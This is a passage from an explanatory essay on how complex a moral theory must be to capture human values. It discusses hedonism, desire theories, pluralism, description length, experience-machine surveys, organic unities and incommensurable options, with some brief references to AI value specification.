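# How complex a moral theory must be to capture human values

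## What it means for a moral theory to be complex

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right and which outcomes are good. Some philosophers have proposed very short ones. Classic utilitarianism, the view of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, is roughly "maximise happiness". Other philosophers think that no theory that short could match what people value, and a few think that no theory of manageable length could. The disagreement raises the questions of whether a single sentence could capture everything that matters, and what would show that it could not.

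The sentence "Maximise happiness" has two parts. "Happiness" stands for a theory of value, an account of what makes outcomes or lives better or worse. "Maximise" adds a rule about acts. A moral theory includes both, but a person can accept one without the other. For example, she may think that happiness is the only good thing and also that a surgeon must not kill one patient to make five others happy. The debate over complexity mostly concerns the theory of value.

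Monists hold that there is one basic value, while pluralists hold that there are several, which do not reduce to one another. A hedonist, for example, is a monist who thinks that pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad, so she thinks a friendship is good to the extent that it brings pleasure or spares pain. A pluralist can hold that friendship is good in itself, and that a woman whose friend is only pretending is missing something good even if she never finds out. Monists can still accept that many sorts of things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives the example of G. E. Moore, who thought that all the different good things are good because they have more or less of one simple property, goodness.

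### When a theory is adequate

Philosophers usually test a moral theory against considered judgements, which are the moral verdicts on cases that a person still holds after calm and informed thought. An example is the verdict that a sheriff should not frame an innocent man to quiet a riot. John Rawls gave the test an unusually exact form in his *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He called a set of principles an "explication" of a body of judgements if any competent person who applied the principles to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. He held that the only way to show that an explication fails is to find considered judgements on specifiable cases where the principles yield no verdict or a contrary one.

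The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the usual counterexample to hedonism, Robert Nozick's experience machine. People on the machine believe that they are seeing friends and winning prizes, and they get all the pleasure of doing so, though they have no real friends and accomplish nothing. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing to plug in should seem irrational, but it does not.

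Whether the counterexample succeeds, however, depends on what the theory is required to do. From here on, a theory counts as adequate if its verdicts agree with a chosen target, to a stated accuracy, over a stated range of cases. Changing any one of the target, the accuracy or the range can change whether the theory is adequate.

Whether a case counts against a moral theory depends on whose judgements the theory is meant to capture. If they are those of one person who would happily plug into the experience machine, the machine is no objection to hedonism. If they are a population's, people will disagree, and where sixty in a hundred judge one way and forty the other, any theory that yields a single verdict contradicts at least forty of them. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* still defends using public opinion for verdicts on cases, because philosophers' prior commitment to principles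 taints their verdicts. Rawls dealt with disagreement by counting a judgement as considered only if it was stable among competent judges. If a third of them favoured one side, a third favoured the other, and a third could not decide, none of their verdicts counted. This makes it easier for a simple theory to succeed, because it does not have to match verdicts on disputed cases.

A further possible target is what people would value after reflection. Reflective equilibrium is the state that a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements to each other until they fit. Rawls's example concerns blame. People often condemn others for traits which those others could not have avoided, and on being shown that this conflicts with a principle they accept, they frequently withdraw the condemnation and keep the principle. In the narrow version of the method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia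 of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person only smooths out irregularities in the judgements she began with. In the wide version she considers every principle that she might plausibly accept, with the arguments for and against it, and her outlook may change radically. "Maximise happiness" could therefore clash with someone's present judgements and still fit her judgements after wide reflection, if her reluctance about the machine were among the things that went. (Whether intuitions deserve authority in the first place is a separate dispute.)

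The range of cases matters just as much. In 1951 Rawls excluded all hypothetical cases and preferred cases likely to arise in ordinary life. That rule excludes the experience machine. Hedonism does fairly well on everyday cases, since friendship, knowledge and freedom tend to make people happier, and hedonists and pluralists mostly reach the same verdicts. Moral philosophers since then have relied heavily on invented cases designed to separate these goods from happiness.

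Whether a theory succeeds also depends on how much error is permitted. Suppose the range contains a thousand cases and hedonism gives the wrong verdict on ten. Someone who demands a perfect match must reject it, while someone who tolerates errors in one case out of fifty can keep it. Instead of counting cases, Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that deals partly with AI alignment, measures success by the share of all achievable value that somebody would realise by pursuing the theory. It mentions 90% and even 20% as possible thresholds. A theory can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If one of the ten wrong verdicts concerns the outcome that hedonism ranks highest, a person who follows the theory to the letter will aim at that outcome and may realise little of the achievable value, even though the theory is right in 99% of cases.

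### Four measures of complexity

If "maximise happiness" does fail, anyone who concludes that the right theory is complex has to say in what respect. People who discuss this tend to conflate four measures of complexity: the number of basic values, the length of the theory's shortest statement, the structure needed to combine the values, and the computing time needed to apply the theory.

The most familiar way to measure a moral theory's complexity is to count its basic values. Rawls used a similar measure. He thought that, other things being equal, an explication is better the fewer principles it uses, and that nothing is gained if every case or class of cases needs its own principle. But the count depends on how values are grouped. "Well-being" may be shorthand for several things, including pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, and a theory on which only well-being matters would then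 be monist in name only. Even hedonism has two basic values, pleasure and the absence of pain, which are distinct because a person can feel pleasure and pain at once, or neither.

A moral theory can take much longer to state in full than its slogan suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Five concern the link between acts and outcomes, including the claims that rightness depends on actual rather than foreseeable consequences, and on the consequences of the act itself rather than those of a general rule. The other six help settle which outcomes are better. They include the claims that only pleasure and pain determine an outcome's value (hedonism), that total happiness matters rather than the average per person, and that equal benefits count equally whoever receives them. Most pairs of the eleven claims are logically independent, so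 someone could accept one and deny the other.

Two theories may also include the same values but combine them differently. One pluralist adds up pleasure and knowledge, another ranks any gain in knowledge above any gain in pleasure, and a third accepts Moore's principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

A salad bar example in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) helps distinguish the measures. A diner wants to make the best salad from thirty ingredients. If the taste of a salad were the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, thirty numbers would describe her preferences completely, and she could find the best salad in thirty steps by taking everything with a positive score. But she loves pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately, and together they disgust her. If every combination can have its own taste,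 a full description of her preferences could need a separate number for each of 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and trying them at one per second would take about 34 years. The ingredients are the same in both versions, but the change in how they combine increases both the length of the description and the time needed to use it.

A moral theory can be short and still take a very long time to apply, so the difficulty of applying a theory doesn't show that it is long. Suppose the diner's thirty ingredients interact only in pairs. Then 465 numbers describe the diner's taste exactly, one for each ingredient and one for each of the 435 pairs. But in the worst case, the time every known method takes to find the best salad grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. Computer scientists call such problems intractable. Stenseke argues that most of the problems posed by the main families of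 moral theory are intractable in this way, at least for anyone who wants the best answer rather than a decent one. If he is right, people cannot apply even a short theory exactly.

Arbital describes a more extreme case of the same separation, a program that picks out human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. The program might be very short, but it would take too much computation for anyone to run, and running it would wrong the creatures it simulated.

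### Description length

Length has an exact mathematical definition, and the claim that human value has no short description depends on it. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of digits *s* and a programming language *U*,

K_U(s) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = s,

where |p| is the length of the program *p*.

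A short program can produce a string of a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. It only has to print "01" half a million times, which takes a few hundred bits of code at most. If the string instead records a million flips of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will produce it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. The best anyone can do is store the digits and print them.

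To apply this to a theory of value, let each digit stand for a verdict on one comparison, 1 if the first outcome is better and 0 if it is not. The description length of the theory is then the length of the shortest program that gives all the verdicts over the chosen range. Verdicts generated by one rule would be like the alternating digits, while verdicts with no pattern would be like the coin flips. Human judgements presumably lie somewhere between, and the disagreement is about how close they are to either extreme.

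The complexity of a string also depends on how much error is allowed. If some digits may be wrong, the relevant program is the shortest one that gets enough of them right. At an error rate of 50%, even a million coin flips, recorded as ones and zeros, have a very short adequate description, because either a million ones or a million zeros will match at least half of them.

Description length depends on the language in which one writes the programs, though only up to a point. A program for one language will run in another if one puts an interpreter in front of it, so for any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that

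|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c for every string s.

The constant depends on the two languages, not on the string, and it can be enormous. In *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, Müller takes an ordinary computer and a particular record of a million coin flips, and builds a second computer from them. Given the one-bit program "0", the new machine prints the million flips. Given any input that starts with "1", it drops the "1" and behaves like the ordinary machine. It can therefore compute everything the ordinary machine can, using programs at most one bit longer.

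This machine is clearly rigged. Müller tried to formalize that judgment by giving less weight to computers that are hard for others to simulate, but he proved that no such weighting exists over the set of all computers. He argues that other attempts must also fail, because one can always relabel the objects that the strings describe.

The constant for translating between languages, if moderate, hardly matters for long strings. But Soklakov (2012), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, points out that the complexity of very simple objects, such as the fundamental laws of physics, may be no bigger than the constant. The same is true of short moral theories. Suppose that hedonism takes 300 bits in one language and a pluralism with five values takes 500, and that translation into or out of a second language adds up to 2,000 bits. The pluralism may well be shorter in the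 second language, whereas a theory of ten million bits would still need at least 9,998,000. The common claim that hedonism is simpler than pluralism is therefore harder to make precise than the apparently bolder claim that every adequate theory is millions of bits long. Even the bolder claim requires fixing the language in advance, without building human values into it.

A moral theory can look short in English because English speakers already share a great deal of knowledge about happiness and friendship, so they can refer to either with one word. Conditional description length accounts for such knowledge by counting only the bits still needed to describe an object once some other information is given. Given a list of the eleven claims in classic utilitarianism, each to be marked true or false, eleven bits are enough to pick out the theory. Many more are needed if the reader has no list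 and doesn't know what pleasure is. Arbital's claim about the complexity of value applies when a designer must finish specifying an AI's goals without letting it learn anything further from humans. A theory could require a long description in that case but quite a short one if the AI could consult a human.

### Long definitions and long consequences

A value with a one-word name may still need a long definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its entry on pluralism that there is probably no one thing that people call friendship, and that many proposed basic goods seem plausible because the words for them are so broad. A definition of friendship has to settle whether it includes a business contact one happens to like, an old schoolmate one never sees, or an affection that only one side feels. Each answer makes the definition longer, unless it follows from what the definition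 already says.

Arbital makes the same point about "worthwhile happiness" by imagining a person who tries to explain the phrase to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human being in a simulated world. The person rejects each proposal, and each rejection adds a preference that did not follow from the earlier ones. The entry presents this only as an aid to intuition. It assumes that no shorter rule explains the rejections, and that the person would reject the wire, which a thoroughgoing hedonist would accept.

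The opposite mistake is to infer a complex theory from complicated behaviour. Even a page on the discussion site LessWrong that defends the complexity of value concedes that the single desire to survive produces innumerable actions and subgoals. A hedonist can say that people should keep promises, tell the truth and protect one another's freedom because these usually make people happier. She can also advise people not to think about happiness when they decide what to do, since someone who aims at the greatest happiness all day may well produce less of it than someone who simply cares about her friends. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right action, which fixes what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method a person should use to decide.

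A moral life full of apparently separate values is therefore roughly what we would expect under either pluralism or a sensible version of hedonism. To tell the two apart, we need people who have thought carefully about cases in which friendship, knowledge or freedom brings no extra happiness, and who still want these things.

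## What simple theories of value leave out

To find what a theory of value leaves out, philosophers usually compare two lives or outcomes that are alike in everything the theory counts. The theory must rank the two equal, so if people still prefer one, it has left out something they value. Philosophers then try to identify what that is.

This method of counterexample is more powerful than it looks. Suppose a theory takes account of only some features of an outcome *x*, written f(x), and turns them into a value by a rule *g*, so that

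V(x) = g(f(x)).

Suppose a theory assigns a life x the value V(x) by applying some rule to f(x), the features of the life that the theory counts. If f(x) = f(y), then V(x) = V(y), whatever the rule is. So one convincing example of two lives with the same pleasures but different values refutes every theory that counts only pleasure, however it weighs one pleasure against another. Anyone who accepts that the two lives differ in value has to add a feature to f, but the example doesn't show how much that feature is worth. The feature can also be hard to identify, because two lives that differ in one way nearly always differ in others.

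### Pleasure

Bentham measured a pleasure by factors such as its intensity and duration, and thought its source irrelevant. On his view, two lives with the same pleasures are equally good. Nozick (1974) argued against views of this kind in *The Experience Machine*, giving three reasons for refusing to plug into a machine that could simulate any experience. People want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

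Nozick tried to separate these reasons by imagining more machines. A transformation machine would give the customer whatever character she wanted before she plugged into the experience machine, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results she would have produced herself. He thought something would still be missing, and tentatively suggested that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

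People who refuse the experience machine give up pleasure, but choosing between two lives that feel the same requires no such sacrifice. Nozick gave an example of such a pair in 1989. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few parents would wish this life on a child, though it feels exactly like the same life with honest critics and a loving family.

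A hedonist can reply that sincerity matters as a means to pleasure. Deceptions usually come out, and people who have learned to dread deception still dread it in a story where it stays hidden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports another reply, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, to those who prefer a real life to an identical simulated one. They argue that the person in the real life does some good for others, and readers may confuse a morally better life with one that is better for her. This reply works less well in the case of the deceived man, who can treat his wife and children equally well whether or not he is deceived.

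Mill tried to improve hedonism by ranking some pleasures as higher than others. Pleasure is still the only basic value, but the theory becomes longer because, as Nozick points out, the hedonist must then settle how much higher each pleasure is and whether enough of a lower one can outweigh it. The change also does not help with the deceived man, whose pleasures feel the same in either life.

### Experiments on the experience machine

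Philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's story. But many had reasons that the story rules out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected one of the story's stipulations, for example because they worried that the machine would malfunction, and some said they had responsibilities to others.

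Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment by asking 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version, to imagine learning that they had been on the machine all along and could now unplug. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to return to them. The share was 13% among those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be averse to risk.

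With groups this small, 54% and 50% are both compatible with an even split, and 13% is three students. De Brigard also didn't test Nozick's own version on any group. The prison result shows mainly that people dislike prison, and a pluralist can agree that contact with reality isn't worth a life sentence. Rowland (2017) observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias is still present but now favours the machine.

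Weijers tried to neutralise it. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and must now choose one for good. Life on the machine would be vastly more enjoyable. About 45% of 77 students thought reality would be best for Boris, whereas 84% had chosen reality for themselves in Nozick's version.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a later talk, breaks this gap of about 40 points into steps. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added the last 12. Only the last step targets status quo bias alone, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens it too. On these figures, the bias explains between 12 and 24 of the original 84 points. That is a good deal, but if people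 cared only about pleasure, almost nobody would have chosen reality for Boris.

The 55% who chose the machine for him need not be hedonists either. Rowland points out that a person can value reality and still think that a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. In Rowland's version, Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants (90%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey had no option for "equally good", the answer a hedonist would give. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two options, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A more serious difficulty is that choosing reality in this version gives up no pleasure, so even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true, but isn't certain, loses nothing by choosing it. The 90% is therefore good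 evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

People seem to want contact with reality partly because they want contact with other people. Weijers offered 140 American adults an experience machine, and 58% refused it. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all accepted machines, so they would have no more contact with them whether or not they accepted one too. Only 32% of this group refused. A hedonist can explain the drop by saying that life outside the machine would now be lonely, and loneliness is painful. A pluralist can say that real friendship made reality worth choosing, and that in the second version refusing the machine no longer preserves it. The results fit either explanation, but they suggest that "contact with reality" covers several things.

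Small changes to the thought experiment also affect people's answers. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71% refused an experience machine, but only 47% refused a pill that would give them the pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill tests something different, because someone who has taken it still sees the world as it is. Among those who chose reality, Guido Löhr found signs that 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople had not imagined the case as described.

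The way people ordinarily talk about well-being gives hedonism some support. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that judgements about whether somebody is "happy", "doing well" or has a "good life" depend far more on the person's psychology than on external conditions. A theory based only on mental states might therefore agree with most everyday judgements, and be adequate for someone willing to tolerate errors in cases such as a husband who is happy but deceived.

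### Getting what one wants

Another short theory is that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. It easily accounts for the deceived man, who wanted his wife to be faithful and not merely to seem so. It also looks simple, because the theorist can let people's desires determine what is good for them instead of listing friendship, knowledge or art.

Some experimental evidence supports counting what a person gets separately from what he believes he gets. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) designed an experiment in which people choose for another participant, Alex, and can satisfy his preferences without changing his beliefs. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 29% cared about both beliefs and reality, and 22% cared only about beliefs. A theory that counts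 only mental states could still be adequate for that last group.

The experience machine is a problem for desire theories too, though philosophers usually suppose that it is a problem only for hedonism. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) questions this supposition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt it, which is that a minority of people want to plug in. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, their lives would go best inside the machine.

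Odd desires provide matched pairs of cases for testing desire theories of well-being. *The Elements of Well-Being* collects three such desires from earlier philosophers: to have a saucer of mud for its own sake, to count all the grass on a street's lawns, and to have as many radios playing as possible. Suppose one woman wants above all to count blades of grass, another wants just as strongly to understand how plants grow, and both succeed. A desire theory ranks the two successes equally, but most people do not. A desire theorist can answer that readers are imagining how tedious they themselves would find the counting.

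Other desires rest on mistakes. A man who wants to marry a woman because he thinks she is honest gains little by marrying her if she is dishonest. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only the desires people would have if they knew the relevant facts. This does not help with the grass-counter, who may already know all the relevant facts.

Amartya Sen and others have raised a harder problem, which is that people who live with hardship for long enough often learn to want only what they can get. A woman whose family never let her go to school may hope for nothing more than a quiet day, and usually get one. Another woman has an education and large ambitions, and achieves most of them. If only the fulfilment of desires counts, the first woman may be better off than the second.

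A desire theorist can say that the first woman would want more if she knew what schooling was like. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends such theories against several objections, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the informed preferences. But the theory is no longer simple, because it has to specify which facts a person must know and which ways of acquiring a desire disqualify it. It is hard to choose these conditions without already having a view about what is good for the person.

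### Shares and deserts

Hedonists and desire theorists can both say that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. Suppose everyone in a village of a hundred people has 50 units of welfare, while in another village of the same size, half the people have 90 and half have 10. Both villages have a total of 5,000 units, but most people think the first is better.

The best reply is that people who prefer the first village are really thinking about money. An extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so sharing money equally tends to raise total welfare. The villages are compared in units of welfare, which already include that effect, and people have no practice comparing shares of welfare directly. This is a serious reply, but many people who understand it still prefer the first village.

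A theory that counts only the total happiness in a life ignores the order in which it comes. Nozick compares a life in which happiness steadily rises with one that has the same total but in which happiness steadily falls. Most people would prefer the first, and he thinks they would even give up some happiness to have it. A hedonist can't explain this preference by saying that people in the rising life enjoy looking forward, because the total already includes that enjoyment.

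W. D. Ross used matched pairs systematically in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He first compares two worlds with equal pleasure, one of virtuous people and the other of vicious people. He thinks the first is plainly better, so he concludes that virtue is good in itself. He then imagines two worlds with equal pleasure and pain and equal virtue and vice. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. He prefers the first, so he counts happiness in proportion to desert as another good. Finally, he imagines two worlds equal in all these respects, except that the people in one understand nature far better, and he adds knowledge, for a total of four intrinsic goods including pleasure.

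Each comparison holds fixed the goods that Ross has already found, so those goods can't explain the new difference. A monist will answer that virtue and knowledge are valuable because they make people happier, and that rewards and punishments make people happier by discouraging crime. Ross's worlds are meant to exclude this answer, but they are hard to imagine properly. If the vicious people enjoy as much pleasure as the virtuous ones, something, perhaps a better climate, must make up for the cheating and cruelty. A reader who forgets the climate will prefer the virtuous world because it seems happier, which is a reason a hedonist accepts.

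Ross thought that four goods were enough because others are compounds of them. Mutual love, for example, is a blend of two people's good dispositions towards each other, their knowledge of each other, and the pleasure they take in both. (Moore's organic unities make it doubtful that one can find the value of such a blend by adding up its parts.)

### Frankena's list

Arbital quotes a much longer list by William Frankena, with eighteen entries, of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. Some are conditions or feelings, such as life, consciousness, health, strength, pleasure and contentment. Others concern how people treat one another, such as virtue, friendship, cooperation and a just distribution of goods. The list also includes truth, understanding, wisdom, beauty, aesthetic experience, freedom, achievement, self-expression, harmony in one's own life, peace,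 security, adventure, novelty and a good reputation.

One could object that many items on this list are means to others. Arbital tests whether people want freedom only because it makes them happy by asking what an agent that wanted only happiness would produce if it could do almost anything. A weak agent might well promote freedom, because a little more freedom usually makes people a little happier. A powerful agent would have more efficient ways to produce happiness. Arbital expects it to create a great many brains set to maximum happiness, which would not need freedom.

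Showing that A does not reduce to B requires both that A would disappear once there were easier ways to get B and that people think something of value would be lost with it. The first condition is not enough on its own. Someone who could get food, houses and travel directly would not bother with money, but money is still a means to those things, and nobody would regret its absence.

Used this way, the test shortens the list a little. Suppose a woman with a weak heart felt well, lived as long as anyone else and could climb mountains. Hardly anyone would think her weak heart itself made her life worse, so health looks like a means to comfort, long life and activity. Friendship stays on the list because most people would regard the happy brains' lack of friends as a great loss, even though no brain feels lonely.

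The example of the brains takes away freedom, friendship, knowledge and activity all at once, so someone who recoils from it may object to the loss of only one of them. To test freedom separately, we have to restore the others, as Ross would, and imagine a servant who is contented, well informed and much loved, but whose master would never let her leave. Many people still think that she lacks something. A hedonist will suspect that they are influenced by thoughts of real masters, who seldom keep their servants happy.

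A monist can also accept every item that survives and say that they are all parts of well-being, the only basic value. Whether this makes the theory simpler depends on how well-being is defined. If it is defined as a list of ten goods with rules for weighing them, the monist has one basic value instead of ten, but her theory is no shorter than the pluralist's, because both need the list and the rules.

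One can test a proposed definition by giving it, without the list, to somebody who knows the facts about human life but has no idea what is good for people. The definition provides at least some information if she can use it to work out that the deceived man is badly off. "What a person would want if she knew the facts" partly passes, because she can investigate what people would want under that condition, but "whatever makes a life go well" gives her nothing to investigate. Even a good definition of well-being would leave out the just distribution on Frankena's list, because how welfare is shared between two villagers is not part of either one's well-being.

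| Feature | Case that supports it | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality | The deceived man, and the same life with a sincere family | Deception usually leads to pain, and people can't imagine it away |
| Desires for worthwhile things | Counting blades of grass, and understanding how plants grow | Readers imagine their own tedium |
| Desires not shaped by hardship | The woman who has learned to want little | She would want more if she knew the facts |
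| Equality between people | Two villages with the same total welfare | People are thinking of money, which does more for the poor |
| The shape of a life | Rising and falling happiness with the same total | People count the pleasure of looking forward twice |
| Virtue | Ross's worlds with equal pleasure | Virtue normally makes other people happier |
| Desert | Ross's worlds where the virtuous or the vicious are happy | Rewards and punishments discourage crime |
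| Knowledge | Ross's worlds with more or less understanding | Knowledge is useful, and people enjoy it |
| Friendship | Happy brains without friends | Friends are the usual source of happiness, so people can't picture bliss without them |
| Freedom | The contented servant who may not leave | Real masters seldom keep their servants happy |

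## How the parts of a theory of value must combine

A theory of value needs both a list of basic values, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship, freedom and desert, and a rule for combining them. Without the rule, we couldn't tell whether a life with more friendship is better than one with more knowledge, even if philosophers agreed on a complete list. The simplest rule is to give each value a score and add up the scores.

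Some ordinary judgements conflict with that rule whatever scores one chooses, and others conflict with much larger families of formulas. Arguments from such judgements restrict the form a theory can take, but they don't necessarily show that it must be longer, because a formula of another form may take no more bits to write down.

### Values that interact

*The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value additive if the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore warned against assuming that value is additive. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody sees it, and that being conscious of something often has little value, since people are conscious of plenty of dull things. Yet he thought it very good to be conscious of a beautiful object.

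On Moore's view the parts keep whatever value they would have alone, and the extra value belongs to the whole. For a whole with two parts, A and B, this amounts to

V(A and B together) = V(A) + V(B) + I(A, B),

where I(A, B) is the extra value, which can be negative. Value is additive if I is always zero.

Moore gives a more troublesome case in a later chapter, *The Ideal*. Pleasure usually makes things better, but Moore held that when a man enjoys another person's pain, more enjoyment makes things worse, even if the amount of pain stays the same. He thought such cruelty just as odious when the victim is imaginary, so pity for a real victim can't explain the judgement.

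No sum of separate scores fits this pattern. Imagine a kind woman at a concert, who either enjoys it or feels nothing, and a cruel man watching a beating, who either enjoys it or feels nothing. Let s be the score for the scene and p the score for the presence or absence of pleasure. The two judgements then require

s(concert) + p(yes) > s(concert) + p(no), so p(yes) > p(no),

s(beating) + p(yes) < s(beating) + p(no), so p(yes) < p(no).

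No pair of numbers satisfies both. The proof uses only which outcome is better, and never by how much, so squaring the total or rescaling it in any other way that keeps the order doesn't help. (Rescaling can rescue a formula that multiplies positive scores, because a product ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of the logarithms does.)

A hedonist will deny the second judgement. She can say that the cruel man's pleasure is good in itself, and that people recoil because men who enjoy beatings tend to cause more of them. Moore makes the victim imaginary to rule out this explanation, but a man who enjoys imaginary torture is also dangerous, and it is hard to set that aside. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle more generally.

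The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts judgements of this sort but still holds that total value is the sum of the scores on separate values. Like Ross, he appeals to desert. A state in which a vicious person is happy is worse because she doesn't have what she deserves, and if desert is included in the list of values, the scores add up to the right total. He regards additivity as a constraint on how to describe our values, so when the scores seem not to add up, that is a reason to revise the list.

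It is always possible to make value additive by revising the list of things that have value, so doing this settles little about complexity. In the extreme case, "overall value" could be the only item on the list, and the sum would be trivially correct. Whether value is additive is a substantive question only after the list is fixed. Schwarz's revision shortens a theory if one rule about desert replaces many separate exceptions, but leaves it as long as before if every exception needs its own new item.

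### What interaction does to matched pairs

The possibility of interaction also weakens some arguments from matched pairs of cases. James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy drowning and watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that such arguments assume each feature contributes the same amount in every case. If features interact, the difference between killing and letting die could not matter in Rachels's cases but matter a great deal when a surgeon considers killing one patient to save five.

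A pair of cases that are equal in value, like Rachels's, therefore proves much less than a pair that differ. If cases have ten yes-or-no features, there are 512 ways to set the other nine while varying one. One careful comparison is enough if value is additive, because the feature then makes the same difference in all 512 settings. But if any combination of features can matter, that comparison leaves the other 511 settings untested.

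As with the salad, interaction also adds to the numbers that a theory must contain. Let each of the ten features x₁, …, x₁₀ be 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and let an outcome with none of them have value 0. Any assignment of values to the outcomes then has the form

V = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …,

with one weight for each feature, pair, triple and so on. A theory needs 10 weights if values simply add, 55 if they also interact in pairs, and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 if every combination can have its own effect. At ten bits per weight, the additive theory takes 100 bits and the unrestricted one 10,230.

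These figures are maximums, and the cruelty case comes nowhere near them. Let x₁ stand for somebody's pleasure and x₂ for the presence of a cruel scene that he wants to see. The formula

V = 2x₁ − 5x₂ − 4x₁x₂

gives 2 for innocent pleasure, −5 for the cruel scene without pleasure and −7 for the cruel scene with it. Adding one weight to the additive theory has fixed the problem. Moore's argument thus rules out a form of theory at a cost of perhaps ten bits. Interaction would force a theory to be long only if there were a great many interactions and they followed no general rule, and a handful of examples can't establish that.

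### Options that no single ranking fits

Every formula so far gives each outcome a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Some pairs of options don't seem to fit this pattern. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) gives the example of a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose a woman has thought hard about both and judges neither better. The accounting firm then offers her another £100 a year. The improved accounting job is better than the original one, so if the original were exactly as good as skydiving, the improved one would have to be better than skydiving. She doesn't think it is. So neither career was better than the other, and they weren't equally good either. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

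Philosophers disagree about how incommensurable options relate to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two meanings of "incommensurable". In the weaker sense, one option can be better than another, but not by any definite amount, as when oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal. Joseph Raz used the word more strictly, for options that one cannot rank at all. He thought that such options are common but, as Boot (2017) notes, that a person can still make a rationally justified choice between them.

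Chang holds that the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart, she argues, was clearly more creative than some very bad painter, and we can imagine improving that painter by small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang claims that one small step in a single respect can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this claim may assume what she is trying to prove. The dispute matters little for the form of the theory, because on either view a single number for each option can't represent the options' values.

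A theory can instead use several complete rankings, and count one option as better than another only if it is higher in all of them. The order dimension of a set of judgements is the smallest number of rankings that reproduces the judgements in this way, including the gaps. Here is an example with six lives, scored from 0 to 3 on three values:

| Life | Friendship | Knowledge | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
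| a₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b₁ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| b₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| b₃ | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on some. Each *b* is then better than every *a* except its partner. For example, b₁ is better than a₂ and a₃, but not a₁, which has more friendship. All other pairs are incomparable. The three columns give three complete rankings that together reproduce these verdicts, however one breaks ties within a column.

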